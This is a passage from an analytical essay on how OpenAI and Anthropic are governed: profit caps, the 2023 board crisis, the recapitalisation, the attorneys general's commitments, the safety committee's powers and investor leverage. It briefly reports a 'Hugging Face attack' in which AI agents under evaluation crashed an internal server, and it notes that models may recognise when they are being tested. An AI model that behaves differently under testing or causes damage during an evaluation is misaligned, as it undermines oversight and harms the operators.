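OpenAI capped those investors' returns at 100 times their original stake, and any profit above that would go to the nonprofit, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains. Somebody who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, so if her share of the profits came to $5 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in 2019 that success would mean "all but a fraction is returned to the world", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

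The cap on Microsoft's returns was probably much lower than 100 times its investment. Obsolete used the economist Anton Korinek's assumptions to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion in a world with AGI, and found that Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that, or under $309 billion. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, so the estimate implies a cap of less than 24 times.

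Under this design, investors' returns were capped, and they had no say over the board. An investor who had already reached the cap would lose nothing if the board held back a profitable model. But OpenAI was far from paying out that much, and until it did, its investors wanted growth as much as other companies' investors did.

### November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. It had the power to do so, and no investor could outvote or replace the directors. The board said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), but the announcement gave no examples.

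More of the reasons for Altman's dismissal came out in court in 2026. Employees had heard almost none of them in the week after it, when they would have mattered. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed him, testified that the board lacked confidence that it was properly informed, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Ilya Sutskever, then a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth.

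Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The threat was credible because Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's compute and held rights to its technology. Employees also had money at stake in a pending sale of their shares to outside investors, at a reported valuation of $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. McCauley resigned after his return, according to Piedmont Exedra. Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, is the only member of that board still serving, according to Inside Philanthropy.

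The dismissal, the board's short statement, the staff protest and Altman's return are well documented, but the reason the board gave in is an inference. The share sale gave employees a financial reason to want Altman back, but nobody has shown how much it influenced them. They may simply have thought the dismissal was unfair, especially as the board had shown them no evidence. According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review later described a breakdown in trust, which is compatible with either explanation.

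Like the buyer of Hart's coal mine, the board depended on people it could not replace. Its power to dismiss Altman did not let it make the researchers stay. To be able to use such a power, a board needs to prepare in advance evidence it can show the staff, a successor they would accept and a compute contract that continues after a change of leadership. OpenAI's directors seem to have had none of these ready.

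### The plan to end nonprofit control

In September 2024, news broke of a plan by Altman that would have taken control of the business away from the nonprofit's board. OpenAI argued some weeks later that it had to restructure so that the for-profit's success could pay for the nonprofit's work.

Two state officials could object. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). As attorney general, Kathy Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in his state. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned him to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.

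OpenAI gave up the plan in May 2025 and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings's office says she and Bonta prompted the change. The same month, OpenAI sent Bonta its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which complained of "serious misconceptions" in the petition. According to Obsolete, the company also told him that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the nonprofit's role.

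OpenAI completed its recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with a 26% stake in the new OpenAI Group worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

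The Foundation's percentage stake has probably fallen since then. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, calculates that if all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion.

The Foundation controls the board through a separate share class, Class N. (Anthropic uses the same letter for shares with no vote.) Bracy (2026) emphasised in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% and still appoint the directors. For now it has both control and a large stake, which gives it a conflict of interest that Anthropic's trustees do not have. If delaying a model cut OpenAI's value by $40 billion, the Foundation would lose about $9 billion at its present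 share. In March it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, so the loss would equal about nine years of grants at that pace. The directors of a health charity might reasonably hesitate over such a loss, even if they thought the delay was right.

### What the nonprofit gave up

The recapitalisation removed the profit cap. Altman argued in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. All the owners now hold ordinary shares and gain in proportion to their holdings.

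A simplified example shows what the change meant for the nonprofit. Suppose investors put in $10 billion with a cap of 100 times, so they can receive at most $1 trillion, and the nonprofit gets only what is left. Let X be the total that the company ever pays out, in trillions of dollars. Once X is above 1, the nonprofit gets X − 1 under the cap. With 26% of ordinary shares it gets 0.26X. The two are equal when:

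X − 1 = 0.26X, so X = 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35

| Total paid out | Investors, with the cap | Nonprofit, with the cap | Nonprofit, with 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $1 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $30 trillion | $1 trillion | $29 trillion | $7.8 trillion |

Below $1.35 trillion the nonprofit does better with ordinary shares. Above that it does worse, and the loss grows quickly. The real figures would differ because caps varied, new investors dilute the 26%, and the warrant offsets some of the loss at high valuations. When OpenAI announced the deal, it did not disclose how many shares the warrant could bring. The exchange was good for the nonprofit if OpenAI becomes a very large software company, but bad if it builds the artificial general intelligence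 its mission describes.

Critics focus on that second case. Obsolete asked why anyone would fight to remove a cap that matters only after extraordinary success, unless investors had begun to expect it. Altman once said that the value AGI might create was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company, partly because control itself has value.

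OpenAI's main reply is that it needed the money. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported Altman's testimony that year that only a for-profit structure could raise enough. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, had already objected that a 100-fold cap hardly limits fundraising. He is right about a cap of that size, since an investor who buys in at a $500 billion valuation would lose nothing to the cap until OpenAI was worth $50 trillion. But a 20-fold cap would matter much sooner, and later investors may have had caps that low or lower. OpenAI can also point out that the nonprofit now has one of the largest endowments in the world, which it would not have without investors.

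### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, and accused Microsoft of helping them. He claimed they had broken a promise to run OpenAI as a charity and had enriched themselves. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he wanted more than $130 billion returned to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the restructuring reversed. OpenAI replied that his donations had come with no such condition, that he had himself pushed for a for-profit company, and that he wanted to hurt a competitor of xAI.

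He lost on 18 May 2026. After a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late. California allows three years for claims about a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it at once and dismissed the claims.

The jury did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the nonprofit's mission. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that Daniel Hemel and John Coates, who teach law at New York University and Harvard, told the jury they saw no problem with the for-profit company, but the court did not have to decide whether they were right. Musk promised to appeal, which the judge suggested would be difficult because the verdict depended on a question of fact. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman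 Feud Latest* (2026) reported an appeal in July, but in a separate trade secrets case that xAI had brought.

The verdict removed the main private challenge to the restructuring, but the two attorneys general can still enforce its terms. At the trial, several of OpenAI's directors testified under oath about how the Foundation uses its powers.

### What OpenAI promised the two states

The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the recapitalisation in return for commitments. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) from the California Attorney General's Office sets out California's terms. Both sides signed it, and it ends only if both agree in writing. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Delaware obtained nearly identical terms in a separate statement. Members of the public are not parties to the memorandum, so they would have to persuade one of the attorneys general to act.

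The Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the Group's directors, and it can also remove them. It keeps these powers as long as it holds the Class N shares, which it may choose to give up. Only the appointment power is described as sole, and in November 2025 Not For Private Gain described the removal power as non-exclusive. Others, presumably the other shareholders, may therefore be able to remove a director the Foundation wants to keep, although they could not choose the replacement. The Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or to sell the company.

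On safety and security issues, the Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the usual balancing duty in a PBC. OpenAI has not published a definition of a safety and security issue, so a compute contract that forces the company to release models quickly might count as a purely financial matter. Even a director who considers only the mission could vote for a fast release if they agree with Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The two have argued that the future is safer if power is "broadly distributed", according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

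The Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the Foundation's board. It reviews how the whole enterprise develops and deploys models, and a contract with the Group gives it an effective right of approval over safety decisions. It can order protective measures, up to stopping a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, may not be a director of the Group, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the same papers as its directors. The memorandum mentions stopping a release but not a training run or an internal test. The general power to require protective measures probably covers those too, but the outcome of a dispute could depend on whether it does.

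A majority of the Group's directors must be independent, which excludes employees and managers. The Group's board itself decides whether a director has other ties that could affect his judgment. Altman is the only manager among its nine members, so eight of the nine can qualify. Not For Private Gain found that six of the nine have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market:

- Altman has invested in some of OpenAI's partners and suppliers.
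- Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- D'Angelo's Quora is a major customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
- David Vélez and Robin Vince run the banks Nubank and BNY, which are both customers.

By that stricter standard, only three of the nine are independent, but some ties matter more than others. Taylor's company depends on OpenAI's models, whereas buying software from OpenAI probably matters little to the head of a large bank.

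The Foundation must also give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the Group, weaker Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The notice does not count until it contains all the material facts. The state's attorney general can hire experts to study it at the Foundation's expense. He cannot veto the change on his own, but if he objects, he has three weeks to negotiate or go to court.

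### The same people on both boards

Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline for naming a second director who does not also sit on the Group's board. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he also joined the safety committee. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making AI systems do what people intend, and later founded a nonprofit that works on the same problem. After his appointment, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sat on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which critics of the company published in October.

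This overlap affects every commitment.

| Commitment | Who can enforce it | Effect of the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints and removes directors | The Foundation's board; the attorneys general | Nine of the 11 people voting on a removal hold the seats in question |
| Only the mission counts on safety | The attorneys general; possibly shareholders, because the rule is in the Group's charter | Directors must ignore investors on one item of the agenda and consider them on the next |
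| The safety committee can stop a release | The committee; the Foundation's board, under its contract with the Group; the attorneys general | Most of the people who would enforce the contract also direct the company that broke it |
| Most directors are independent | The attorneys general, though the Group's board decides who qualifies | The Foundation's directors would have to question their own independence |
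| The state gets notice of major changes | California's attorney general; Delaware's for similar changes | The people who negotiate a deal for the Group decide whether the Foundation accepts it |

If the safety committee ordered a three-month delay and the Group released the model anyway, the committee could ask the Foundation's board to enforce the contract or replace the Group's directors. Either step would need six of 11 votes if everyone took part. Kolter and Christiano would need four more votes from people who had just been on the other side of the dispute. If they failed, they could take the matter to the attorneys general.

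OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance", which is a reasonable concern after 2023. Two separate boards could give staff conflicting instructions in a crisis, and outsiders on the Foundation's board might know little about the company. Todor Markov, a former employee, sees another advantage. Directors who sit on both boards still owe a legal duty to the Foundation's mission, so the attorneys general can act against them if they neglect it. But this remedy would apply only after the directors had made a bad decision.

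The directors who serve on both boards must attend annual training on their separate duties. The Group's chief compliance officer, an employee of the company these directors oversee, provides the training together with outside lawyers.

### How the Foundation used its powers in 2026

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had "formally requested a delay" twice and had delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody had resisted. By the test of Rosenbacke and colleagues, the committee's power is therefore more than a claim on paper. But the public doesn't know which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. The committee's power also hasn't yet been tested by a refusal from the company.

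The Hugging Face attack in July was a harder test. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to one of its evaluations on 27 June, but advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the evaluations three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the safety committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee its investigation.

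The committee may not have the staff to do much more. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them supervise the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the Group was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If he sees it that way, the Foundation is unlikely to look for problems that the Group has not reported. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its head of safety systems explained the decision, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* did not mention the committee.

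In September, Not For Private Gain also reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments. It judged the company compliant on five and "presumed compliant" on eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It suspected breaches of three: the priority of the mission on safety, the independence of directors, and the resources the Group owes the Foundation. These judgments come from committed opponents, but OpenAI could settle several of them by publishing the committee's contract and a list of its interventions.

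On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued both the Foundation and the Group in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack, accusing them of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Those claims rest on general laws rather than on the memorandum. Under the memorandum, senior people from the Group must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and OpenAI must give his office timely information. Yet Bonta says in his complaint that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and commissioned an independent one, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has. No court has tested the allegations.

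### Can guardians do too much?

Critics of OpenAI usually worry that its nonprofit will give way to investors, but Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard are more worried that directors who do not answer to investors may go too far, and damage both the investors and the mission they are supposed to protect. Their paper, summarised in Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026), calls this danger "Ben & Jerry's risk". They counted three companies with guardians of this kind.

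When Unilever bought the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board to look after the brand's social mission. That board largely chose its own members. Any disagreements stayed mostly private for about 20 years, until Ben & Jerry's announced in 2021 that it would stop selling in Israeli-controlled territories. Several American state pension funds sold their Unilever shares, and lawsuits followed. Unilever eventually transferred the rights that allowed sales there to continue, so the board did not get the boycott it wanted. Fried and Reiter argue that the dispute contributed to billions of dollars in lost market value.

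They see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. The board put investors' money at risk, most of its members lost their seats, and several prominent safety researchers later left. They prefer Anthropic's design in one respect, because a large enough majority of investors could reportedly remove its guardians. They concede this also weakens the guardians.

The two cases show that an intervention can backfire, but they are less convincing evidence that the boards' independence from investors was the cause. Ben & Jerry's board lost because Unilever could transfer the sales rights, and OpenAI's lost because the staff could leave. In both cases, somebody else controlled what the board needed to enforce its decision. Directors who answered to investors would probably have avoided the fight by not acting, which would not have helped the mission either.

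The comparison also fails because the two kinds of mistake harm different people. Investors lose money if guardians wrongly block a model, while people outside the company may be hurt if guardians wrongly approve a dangerous one. A company might therefore accept a few unnecessary delays to stop one disaster, although nobody knows how to quantify that tradeoff reliably. Fried and Reiter's warning about vague missions is more convincing. Guardians can defend almost any decision as good for humanity, so it is hard to hold them to account for a bad one.

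Since 2023 the people overseeing OpenAI have shown few signs of overreaching. The company resisted neither of two formal delays, which suggests either that it is cooperative or that the committee chooses its disputes carefully. The Foundation could make itself more independent by giving six of its 11 board seats to people who are not on the Group's board. Those directors would know less about the business and would need their own staff to keep up with it. The memorandum already requires the Group to provide such staff free of charge if the Foundation reasonably asks for them, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable.

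## Raising money without giving up decisions

OpenAI and Anthropic each raised more than $100 billion in 2026 without letting the new investors choose most of the board. Investors who cannot win a vote usually ask for influence by contract. These contracts are private, so outsiders tend to learn about them from leaks, lawsuits or a prospectus.

### Seven kinds of influence

| Term | What the investor gets | Effect on compute | Effect on releases |
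|---|---|---|---|
| Board seat | One vote among several, and the board's papers | A vote on budgets and large contracts | A vote, if the release comes to the board at all |
| Observer seat | The papers and a place in the room, but no vote | Can object early | Can object early |
| Veto over listed matters | The right to block, for example, a sale, large debts or new shares that rank above the investor's | Can block a contract that needs a large loan | None, unless the list mentions releases |
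| Information rights | Accounts and budgets | Shows overspending | Little, since accounts don't cover safety tests |
| Money in stages | The right to withhold an instalment if the company misses a condition | Strong, since less money buys less compute | Strong, if the condition is a product or a sales target |
| Convertible note | A loan that later turns into shares | Can demand repayment if the note never converts | Indirect, through the need for cash |
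| Refusing the next round | Nothing on paper | Strong when cash is short | Indirect, through the need for revenue |

A board seat gives an investor limited control, because a director owes her duties to the company and all its stockholders, even if she also works for the investor. Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital, took on these duties when she joined Anthropic's board as Spark led a funding round in 2023. Microsoft took an observer seat on OpenAI's board after the events of November 2023 and gave it up in July 2024, when competition authorities were examining the partnership.

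The value of a veto depends on its wording. Suppose an investor in Tern, the invented company, may block any borrowing above $1 billion. Tern then needs her consent to borrow $10 billion for a training run, but not to pay for it in cash. Tern might also avoid the veto by renting the chips for five years, which commits it to the same payments without a loan. An investor who wants a say over compute should therefore ask for a contract that counts long leases and capacity commitments as debt.

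Staged payments can influence a release even if the investor has no board seat or veto. Say Tern's investor will pay $5 billion now and another $5 billion if Tern releases its next model by December. In November the safety staff ask for two more months. The board can agree, but the company would then lose the second $5 billion. Tern could avoid this by linking the second payment to the end of the training run, or by extending the deadline automatically whenever the safety committee orders a delay. Augment, a marketplace for private shares, reports on its page *Anthropic's S-1* that Amazon's commitment to Anthropic of up to $33 billion includes instalments that depend on milestones. If any of those milestones is a product launch, that would matter greatly in assessing Anthropic's independence.

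Convertible notes give their holders a lender's rights until they turn into shares. They can also make a company's accounts look alarming. As Anthropic's shares rose in value, so did its debt to noteholders, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. thezvi attributes a reported loss of about $80 billion to this, and notes that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. He considers the notes effectively converted, so their holders have little leverage left as lenders.

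Investors' power to influence a company by threatening to withhold the next round depends on how soon it needs the money. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, and its listing in November added about $105 billion. It has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, of which $70.7 billion fell due within a year of 30 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Its reserves could cover about three years of payments at that rate, ignoring revenue and other costs, so few investors can put pressure on it in 2027. But they cover only about a quarter of its total commitments, so investors will have much more influence later if sales disappoint.

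OpenAI is more exposed. In early 2026 it forecast needing $665 billion for compute over five years, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon’s $50 Billion OpenAI Investment Could Hinge on AGI*. The $122 billion it raised in March would cover less than a fifth of that.

### Letting control depend on results

The idea of letting control shift with events comes from *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (1992). In it, Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton asked when a founder with no money should keep control, when the investor should have it, and when control should depend on how the company is doing.

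Each possible action produces money, which the founder and the investor can divide, and a private benefit that only the founder receives. The best action maximizes the sum of the money and the private benefit. The contract specifies only who will choose the action, and that can depend on a verifiable result such as revenue.

Suppose a founder needs $11 billion from an investor, who will receive all the cash the company earns. The product is equally likely to sell well or badly. Once they know which, someone must decide whether to continue with the founder's ambitious plan or to cut back and rent out the spare chips.

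| Sales | Continue: cash + private benefit | Cut back: cash + private benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 14 + 6 = 20 | 16 + 0 = 16 |
| Bad | 2 + 3 = 5 | 9 + 0 = 9 |

The best choice is to continue if sales are good and cut back if they are bad, but the founder always wants to continue and the investor always wants to cut back.

| Who decides | Investor's expected cash | Expected total value |
|---|---|---|
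| The founder, always | (14 + 2) / 2 = 8 | (20 + 5) / 2 = 12.5 |
| The investor, always | (16 + 9) / 2 = 12.5 | (16 + 9) / 2 = 12.5 |
| The founder if sales are good, the investor if they are bad | (14 + 9) / 2 = 11.5 | (20 + 9) / 2 = 14.5 |

If the founder always decides, the investor expects to get back only $8 billion of his $11 billion, so he won't invest. He could pay her to cut back when sales are bad, but she would want at least $3 billion for her lost private benefit. That would leave him with $6 billion in that case and $10 billion on average, which is still too little. If the investor always decides, he makes a profit but wastes a good plan half the time, and she has no money to pay him not to. The third arrangement gives him enough to invest and produces the most value. An ordinary loan works similarly, because the lender gains power only when the borrower fails to pay.

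Shared or shifting control is not always best. If the founder's private benefit always led her to the most valuable action, she should keep control, and if seeking the highest cash return always led to that action, the investor should have it. The case for letting control shift depends on one of them choosing better in good times and the other in bad times.

The arrangement has a serious flaw for a frontier AI company, because it gives the investor control just when the company is short of money and an early release looks most attractive. Suppose the company has a third option in the bad case, which is to release a half-tested model that brings in $10 billion and does $8 billion of damage to other people. The investor prefers this to cutting back, which would bring in $9 billion, even though the total falls from $9 billion to $2 billion once the damage is counted. The founder may also rush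 out a model before the test date to keep sales above the threshold and stay in control.

A company can keep most of the benefit by transferring only some decisions to the investor. If sales fell below the agreed level, the investor could take over the budget, new compute contracts and the choice of chief executive, while a separate committee would still decide whether to release models. The investor would pay somewhat less for such a contract because it would not include control over releases.

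### Money that depended on OpenAI's structure

In two financing rounds, investors made their money conditional on OpenAI changing its corporate structure. In October 2024 the company raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The investors could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not become a for-profit company within two years. In spring 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, of which $10 billion would come first. The remaining $30 billion would shrink to $10 billion if OpenAI did not complete its restructuring by 31 December 2025.

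OpenAI finished its recapitalisation on 28 October 2025, about a year ahead of the first deadline and two months ahead of the second. SoftBank paid its last instalment in December, even though OpenAI had dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the company. The investors therefore got the return rights they wanted, while the two attorneys general preserved the nonprofit's control rights.

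Investors may have had less influence on the restructuring than their deadlines suggest. News of Altman's plan broke in September 2024, before the October round closed. He may have welcomed a deadline that let him tell the nonprofit's directors and the attorneys general how much money was at stake. The deadlines probably made the change faster and more expensive to abandon, but he may have wanted it anyway.

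OpenAI's 2026 funding also reportedly came with conditions. In February, during negotiations, CNA's *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* relayed a report that Amazon would invest $15 billion upfront and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock market listing. SoftBank and Nvidia each planned to invest $30 billion in three instalments. Reuters could not confirm the terms at the time.

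Amazon had paid all $50 billion by the end of July. According to TMTPost's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, which summarised Amazon's quarterly report, it paid $15 billion in the first quarter, $13.7 billion in the second and $21.3 billion after that. OpenAI had neither listed nor announced AGI, but it had confidentially filed for a listing in June, which might have counted as "pursuing" one. Amazon may also have waived the condition, or the final contract may have used a different one. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Amazon полностью закрыла сделку с OpenAI на $50 млрд*, described the payment as early and reported that Amazon's cloud business would become the exclusive outside cloud provider for OpenAI's Frontier programme.

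If the reported condition was real, it was risky. An AGI milestone worth $35 billion would have rewarded OpenAI for declaring a model more capable, just when outsiders most need a sober assessment of it. A listing condition would have put pressure on OpenAI's schedule instead. Since Amazon has already paid, neither condition can now influence OpenAI's decisions, although similar terms could appear in the next funding round.

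### What public shareholders can do

*Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) warned that public shareholders would have "zero voice" in running Anthropic. The founders' 50.1% makes that nearly true as long as they agree with each other. Before the prospectus came out, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported the argument that investors could override the company's mission. The founders' 50.1% weakens that argument. But a listing gives shareholders some influence that doesn't depend on votes.

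A listed American company must publish financial results every quarter and audited accounts every year, and report certain important events within four business days. Those events include a serious cyberattack on the company but usually not a frightening result in a model test, which shareholders may read about only later, in a general warning about risk.

Such warnings fill nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page IPO filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Some were useful, such as the admission that new models could arrive too fast for the company to evaluate them and build safeguards. According to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, the company also conceded that models may recognise when it is testing them, which limits what the tests can show. But the draft they reviewed did not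 disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research, so shareholders could not use it to check whether safety gets the money the company's language implies.

Shareholders can sue over false statements. Those who buy in a public offering do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them, but those who rely on later statements generally must show intent or recklessness. In June 2025, Apple shareholders sued over the company's statements about when new AI features would reach its assistant, Siri. Such cases discourage companies from promising too much, but they cannot stop a reckless release that the company has described honestly. They also give lawyers a reason to replace specific safety promises with vague ones, which are harder to break.

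Quarterly results let everyone see the effect of a late model. Anthropic's revenue rose about 50%, from $11 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third, Asianet Newsable reported. thezvi, a commentator who worries about AI killing everyone, still called an early figure of $16.8 billion "not good growth" and blamed some unpopular Claude models and a strong rival from OpenAI. Ordinary fund managers are unlikely to be more patient. Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue and that overlapping releases are "inherent to remaining at the frontier", Wang and Soni reported. A falling share price cannot remove the founders, but it makes new capital more expensive and employees' shares less valuable.

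Shareholders can also submit proposals to the annual meeting. These are usually advisory, and companies can generally exclude those about ordinary business, which would probably include release dates. Most AI proposals therefore ask for reports. In 2024, about 17% of votes at Meta and 18% at Alphabet supported proposals for reports on misinformation from generative AI. At Microsoft, a similar proposal received about 21% in December 2023, and one about its AI training data received about 36% a year later.

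These percentages aren't directly comparable, because Microsoft has no controlling founder. If Zuckerberg cast his 61% of Meta's votes against the proposal, about 44% of the other shareholders' votes supported it (17 out of 39). The same calculation for Alphabet, where the two founders have a little over half the votes, gives about 37%. Outside investors at both companies were more interested in AI risk than the official results suggest. All four votes took place before the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, so they are a poor guide to how shareholders would vote on loss of control today.

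### Anthropic lists, and OpenAI waits

Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November 2026 at $83, above its range of $70 to $78. It sold 956.4 million new shares for about $79.4 billion, and the founders sold 23.6 million of their own for about $2 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Anthropic raised another $26 billion through a private placement, a sale to selected buyers outside the public offering. Google and Nvidia agreed to pay $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron $1 billion each, and TSMC $500 million. They paid the public offering price for non-voting Class N shares.

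Anthropic raised about $105 billion after fees by selling roughly a tenth of its equity, and it gave up almost no control. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz's *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that the shares closed at $97.17 on the first day. At that price, the new shares were worth about $13.6 billion more than Anthropic had sold them for. With so many willing buyers, Anthropic could presumably have refused most demands for influence.

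Nearly half of the $26 billion placement was money that investors had already committed. Google's $10 billion reduced what it still owed under an earlier agreement, and AMD's purchase also counted towards an earlier commitment. Several of the buyers also sell chips or cloud services to Anthropic, which may give them influence unrelated to their shares.

After the debut, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace training and deployment for as long as it took to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times. A few weeks earlier, thezvi had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow the frontier on its own. Both can be true if Amodei meant that the company would hold back a model it considered unsafe but otherwise develop models as fast as its rivals. Shareholders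 could hardly enforce the promise, since it has no date or test and Anthropic decides when it is confident. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, noted that the day before trading began, a group of scientists had signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

OpenAI had reportedly aimed to hold its IPO in the last quarter of 2026. In September, Altman told Fortune that this would be an "ill-advised moment to go public", given everything happening with safety. He said the company had work to do on safety and alignment, and on cooperation between the industry and governments (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). In November, Brockman said the company would probably be ready in 2027 (UA.News, *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*).

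Altman's explanation is plausible. A company that has just paused training may not want to explain each pause to public shareholders. But there were also commercial reasons to wait. A prospectus in the autumn would have had to describe the Hugging Face attack while officials were still investigating it, and share buyers could have sued over any mistake in it. Ryan's *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* reports that annualised revenue rose 70% in the third quarter after a difficult first half, so a later listing might also bring a better price.

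OpenAI still depends on investors while its listing is postponed. UA.News reported that it has stepped up private fundraising since the postponement, and private investors can negotiate vetoes and staged payments that buyers on a stock exchange never get. Amazon's preferred shares will turn into ordinary ones if OpenAI lists. Negotiated rights of this kind commonly end at a listing, which may be why a founder who dislikes powerful investors would want one. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* similarly suggested in June that a listing would make Anthropic less dependent on Google and Amazon. The two still hold 28.4% of Anthropic's stock, but Anthropic no longer needs either to agree to a new round.

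### Do investors make companies faster or more careful?

Critics believe that investors push for speed. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Investors do have an incentive to favor speed, since outsiders bear much of the damage from a bad release. Anthropic was preparing to go public when it released a new Opus model, ten days after Amodei published his essay calling for the industry to pace itself. The timing is consistent with pressure from investors, but a company without investors might have done the same to keep up with OpenAI.

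The opposing view is that outside investors ask questions insiders have stopped asking. A founder who has believed in a technology for ten years is not the best judge of a $100 billion data centre. The research firm New Constructs estimated that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion, about a tenth of its value at the offer price. That estimate may be badly wrong, but a board that reads it before signing its next compute contract is better informed than one that hears only from its own finance department.

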